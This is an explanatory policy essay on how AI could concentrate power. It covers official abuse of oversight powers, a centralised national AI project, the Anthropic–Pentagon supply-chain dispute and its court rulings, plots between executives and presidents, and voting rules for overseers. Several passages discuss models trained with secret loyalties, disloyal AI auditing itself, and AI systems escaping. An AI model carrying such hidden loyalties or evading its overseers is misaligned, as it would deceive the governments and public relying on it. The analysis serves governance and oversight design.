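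Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack staff. Even without robots, cheap AI labour would let a president enforce minor laws against every political opponent and replace officials who might refuse orders, including those who run elections.

Officials could abuse oversight powers, because those who delay a model's release may also decide who uses it in the meantime. The White House reportedly controls who receives restricted models, and Constantin identifies this control as part of a programme called Gold Eagle. Nobody has shown that officials used this control to help allies or exclude opponents. But outsiders would struggle to tell because, as Conner points out, the administration has not published the rules for its reviews.

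One reason to trust officials more than executives is that officials face checks that a founder with a controlling share does not. Voters can remove a president, courts can overrule one, and civil servants and soldiers swear to uphold the constitution. Forethought responds that several of these checks work only because governments need people to carry out orders, and AI could replace those people in government as it could in a company.

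### One national project

Some people want the United States to combine frontier AI development in a single government-led programme. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended one modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Forethought argues that this would make a coup easier in several ways:

- Nobody else would understand the project's models well enough to check them for secret loyalties. The project would have to audit itself, possibly using AI that was already disloyal.
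- Other developers would have no models of similar strength to monitor the project's models in sensitive work.
- Without competitors, the project would have less reason to share its best models, so exclusive access would last longer.
- The army and the civil service would depend on one supplier, so a single hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect all of them.

The main arguments for centralising concern other dangers. A single project would not have to race domestic rivals, so it could spend more time on safety. It could also better prevent foreign spies from stealing its models and AI systems from escaping. Forethought accepts these benefits but recommends against centralising unless it is necessary to reduce such risks.

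If a government does create a single project, the report recommends that legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries oversee it. It also recommends a partnership with companies over nationalisation, and suggests letting several organisations sell access to the models. These conditions would help, but inspectors would still have no rival developer's model to use in examining the project's own. This seems the best reason to keep several developers, even if a single project would guard its secrets better.

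### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest test so far of who controls a frontier model began as a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

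The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February 2026 between the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing essential industries, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as indispensable.

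Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon made its formal designation on 3 March and later gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude.

The company filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the government had relied on two procurement laws. It won most of the California case in August and lost the D.C. Circuit case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the 2–1 majority in the D.C. Circuit, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The table draws on the California order and, for the D.C. Circuit case, on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

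| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | A broader supply-chain law from 2018 |
| Is Anthropic a "supply chain risk"? | No | Yes, because it can alter how Claude works, whatever its motive |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, because nothing was urgent enough to skip one | Yes, because a hearing afterwards was sufficient |
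| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stands |

The appeal judges had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law in its case, so the rulings are compatible on that point, but they conflict on why the government acted and whether it had to hear from Anthropic first. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

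### Who should control a model

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law decide what the military may do, and that a supplier able to forbid a lawful operation has a power nobody voted to give it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's justification, also pointed out that Anthropic could change Claude's weights and safeguards, and doubted whether the company would keep the software working during an operation it disliked. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a similar case. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses.

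Anthropic agreed that the government makes military decisions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone, and that surveillance law predates AI that can combine scattered information about millions of people. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The prohibitions on these two uses existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or enforce the terms through the software, and the government eventually conceded that the company had no back door.

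The appeals court replied that Anthropic did not need a back door, because it shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version and the military cannot use an old version forever. This is a good point, and a secret loyalty would also reach an army through an update. A government therefore has good reason to inspect updates from a developer whose leaders might misuse them.

But the designation did not provide for any such inspection. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and under Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic could have avoided the label by accepting one contract term. The government was using a legal power meant to counter sabotage to win a dispute over terms of use. Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the government's terms and being designated.

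Forethought's report lists contractual limits on government use among the safeguards that a leader could not remove alone, since a government cannot rewrite a contract without the supplier's consent. The Anthropic case also makes this safeguard look weaker, because the company kept its limits but lost the customer. Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised these concerns, so such terms restrain a government only if most leading developers insist on them.

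Neither court found that officials wanted to use Claude to seize power, and the Pentagon's spokesman said in February that it had no interest in either prohibited use. Even so, officials used a lawful power over a developer to penalise it within days of its refusal to drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A future official with worse motives would have the same power if the September ruling stands.

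### When insiders and officials act together

The hardest case is when a chief executive and a president want the same thing. Suppose the executive trains a model to favour the president in its advice to government agencies, and the president shields the company from investigation. The executive provides the models and the technical staff. The president commands the army and can order its reviewers to approve a disloyal system they might otherwise have kept out.

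The usual checks then send evidence to the wrong people. A report to a federal agency reveals its source to the plotters. The White House can recall an embedded examiner or classify the records. The classified reporting channels run through inspectors general, whom a president can dismiss. Trump removed about 17 in January 2025. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals had violated the law on advance notice, but did not reinstate anyone. Response time doesn't matter in such a plot, because the federal government never decides to act.

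The leadership of an AI company and the government can overlap even without a plot. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election and then, while still running xAI, led a White House effort to cut federal agencies until May 2025. An xAI employee who suspected him of misusing Grok would have needed some courage to report it to a federal agency, though none of this suggests that he did misuse it.

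A president and a company executive who plot together have reasons to distrust each other. The president would worry that the model was secretly loyal to the executive, and the executive would worry that the government would seize the company once it had what it wanted. The president might bring in independent experts to check the model, which would create more witnesses. A joint plot also involves people in two organisations, any of whom could reveal it. These obstacles mostly slow the plot down, so someone outside it must still be able to act.

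### How many overseers should have to agree

Dividing oversight among several bodies helps only if the rules for acting together are right. Suppose each of three bodies has a 20% chance of being too friendly to a developer to act against it, and a separate 10% chance of being willing to abuse a halting order.

| Who can issue the order | Chance that friendly overseers block a justified order | Chance that abusive officials can issue an unjustified one |
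|---|---|---|
| One agency alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three bodies | 0.8% | 27% |
| Any two of three | 10% | 3% |
| All three together | 49% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three bodies to agree is better than relying on a single agency in both columns. Requiring all three to agree lets a developer block action by winning over any one of them. The percentages are illustrative and assume that the bodies fail independently. If all three do what the same president wants, the figures return to about 20% and 10% under any voting rule.

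A mixed rule could let any one body issue mild, temporary orders but require approval from a second body or a judge to keep a model off the market for longer.

### What each safeguard costs

A second agency provides little protection unless it is outside the president's control, because separate agencies within one administration can merge without a new law. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would answer to two officials there whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help run the center. Supporters think the move could bring the center more attention and money, while critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings.

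Forethought recommends giving information about powerful models to several legislators from every major party. Similarly, the US president may limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders, four from each party. Telling legislators causes no delay if their approval isn't required. However, each additional person could leak the information, and legislators would need technical staff with clearances to help them understand it. The minority party needs its own right to the records, because the majority controls subpoenas and may support the president.

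Courts are independent but often slow, and they defer to the executive on national security. The California court temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic within 17 days of the lawsuit. The D.C. Circuit took 30 days to refuse a similar request and 200 to reach its decision, even on an accelerated schedule, according to the dates in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. When it refused the request, it weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage military technology during a conflict. If capture took eight weeks, only the early rulings would have come in time. Closed hearings can protect secrets, but they also exclude independent experts who might notice a false claim.

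**State governments.** A state attorney general does not work for the president and can investigate when the federal government will not. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and some federal bills would override those laws. States also lack staff cleared for classified work, and involving several states would give spies more places to steal information from.

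Publishing who makes each decision, on what grounds and by what deadline would barely slow the agency down, and it may save time because companies would know what to prepare. Test questions and exact thresholds can stay secret. A plotter would learn something from the published rules, but probably less than from friends inside the agency.

The proposed federal AI whistleblower act would protect reports to any member of Congress, which would help if the White House were involved in the misconduct. Employees can report to Congress and an agency at the same time, so including Congress need not cause delay. But most members have no staff who can safely receive secret technical files. A small bipartisan office in Congress, with cleared engineers and a secure room, would reduce the risk of leaks. Employees could also report there when they suspect both their company's chief executive and the president.
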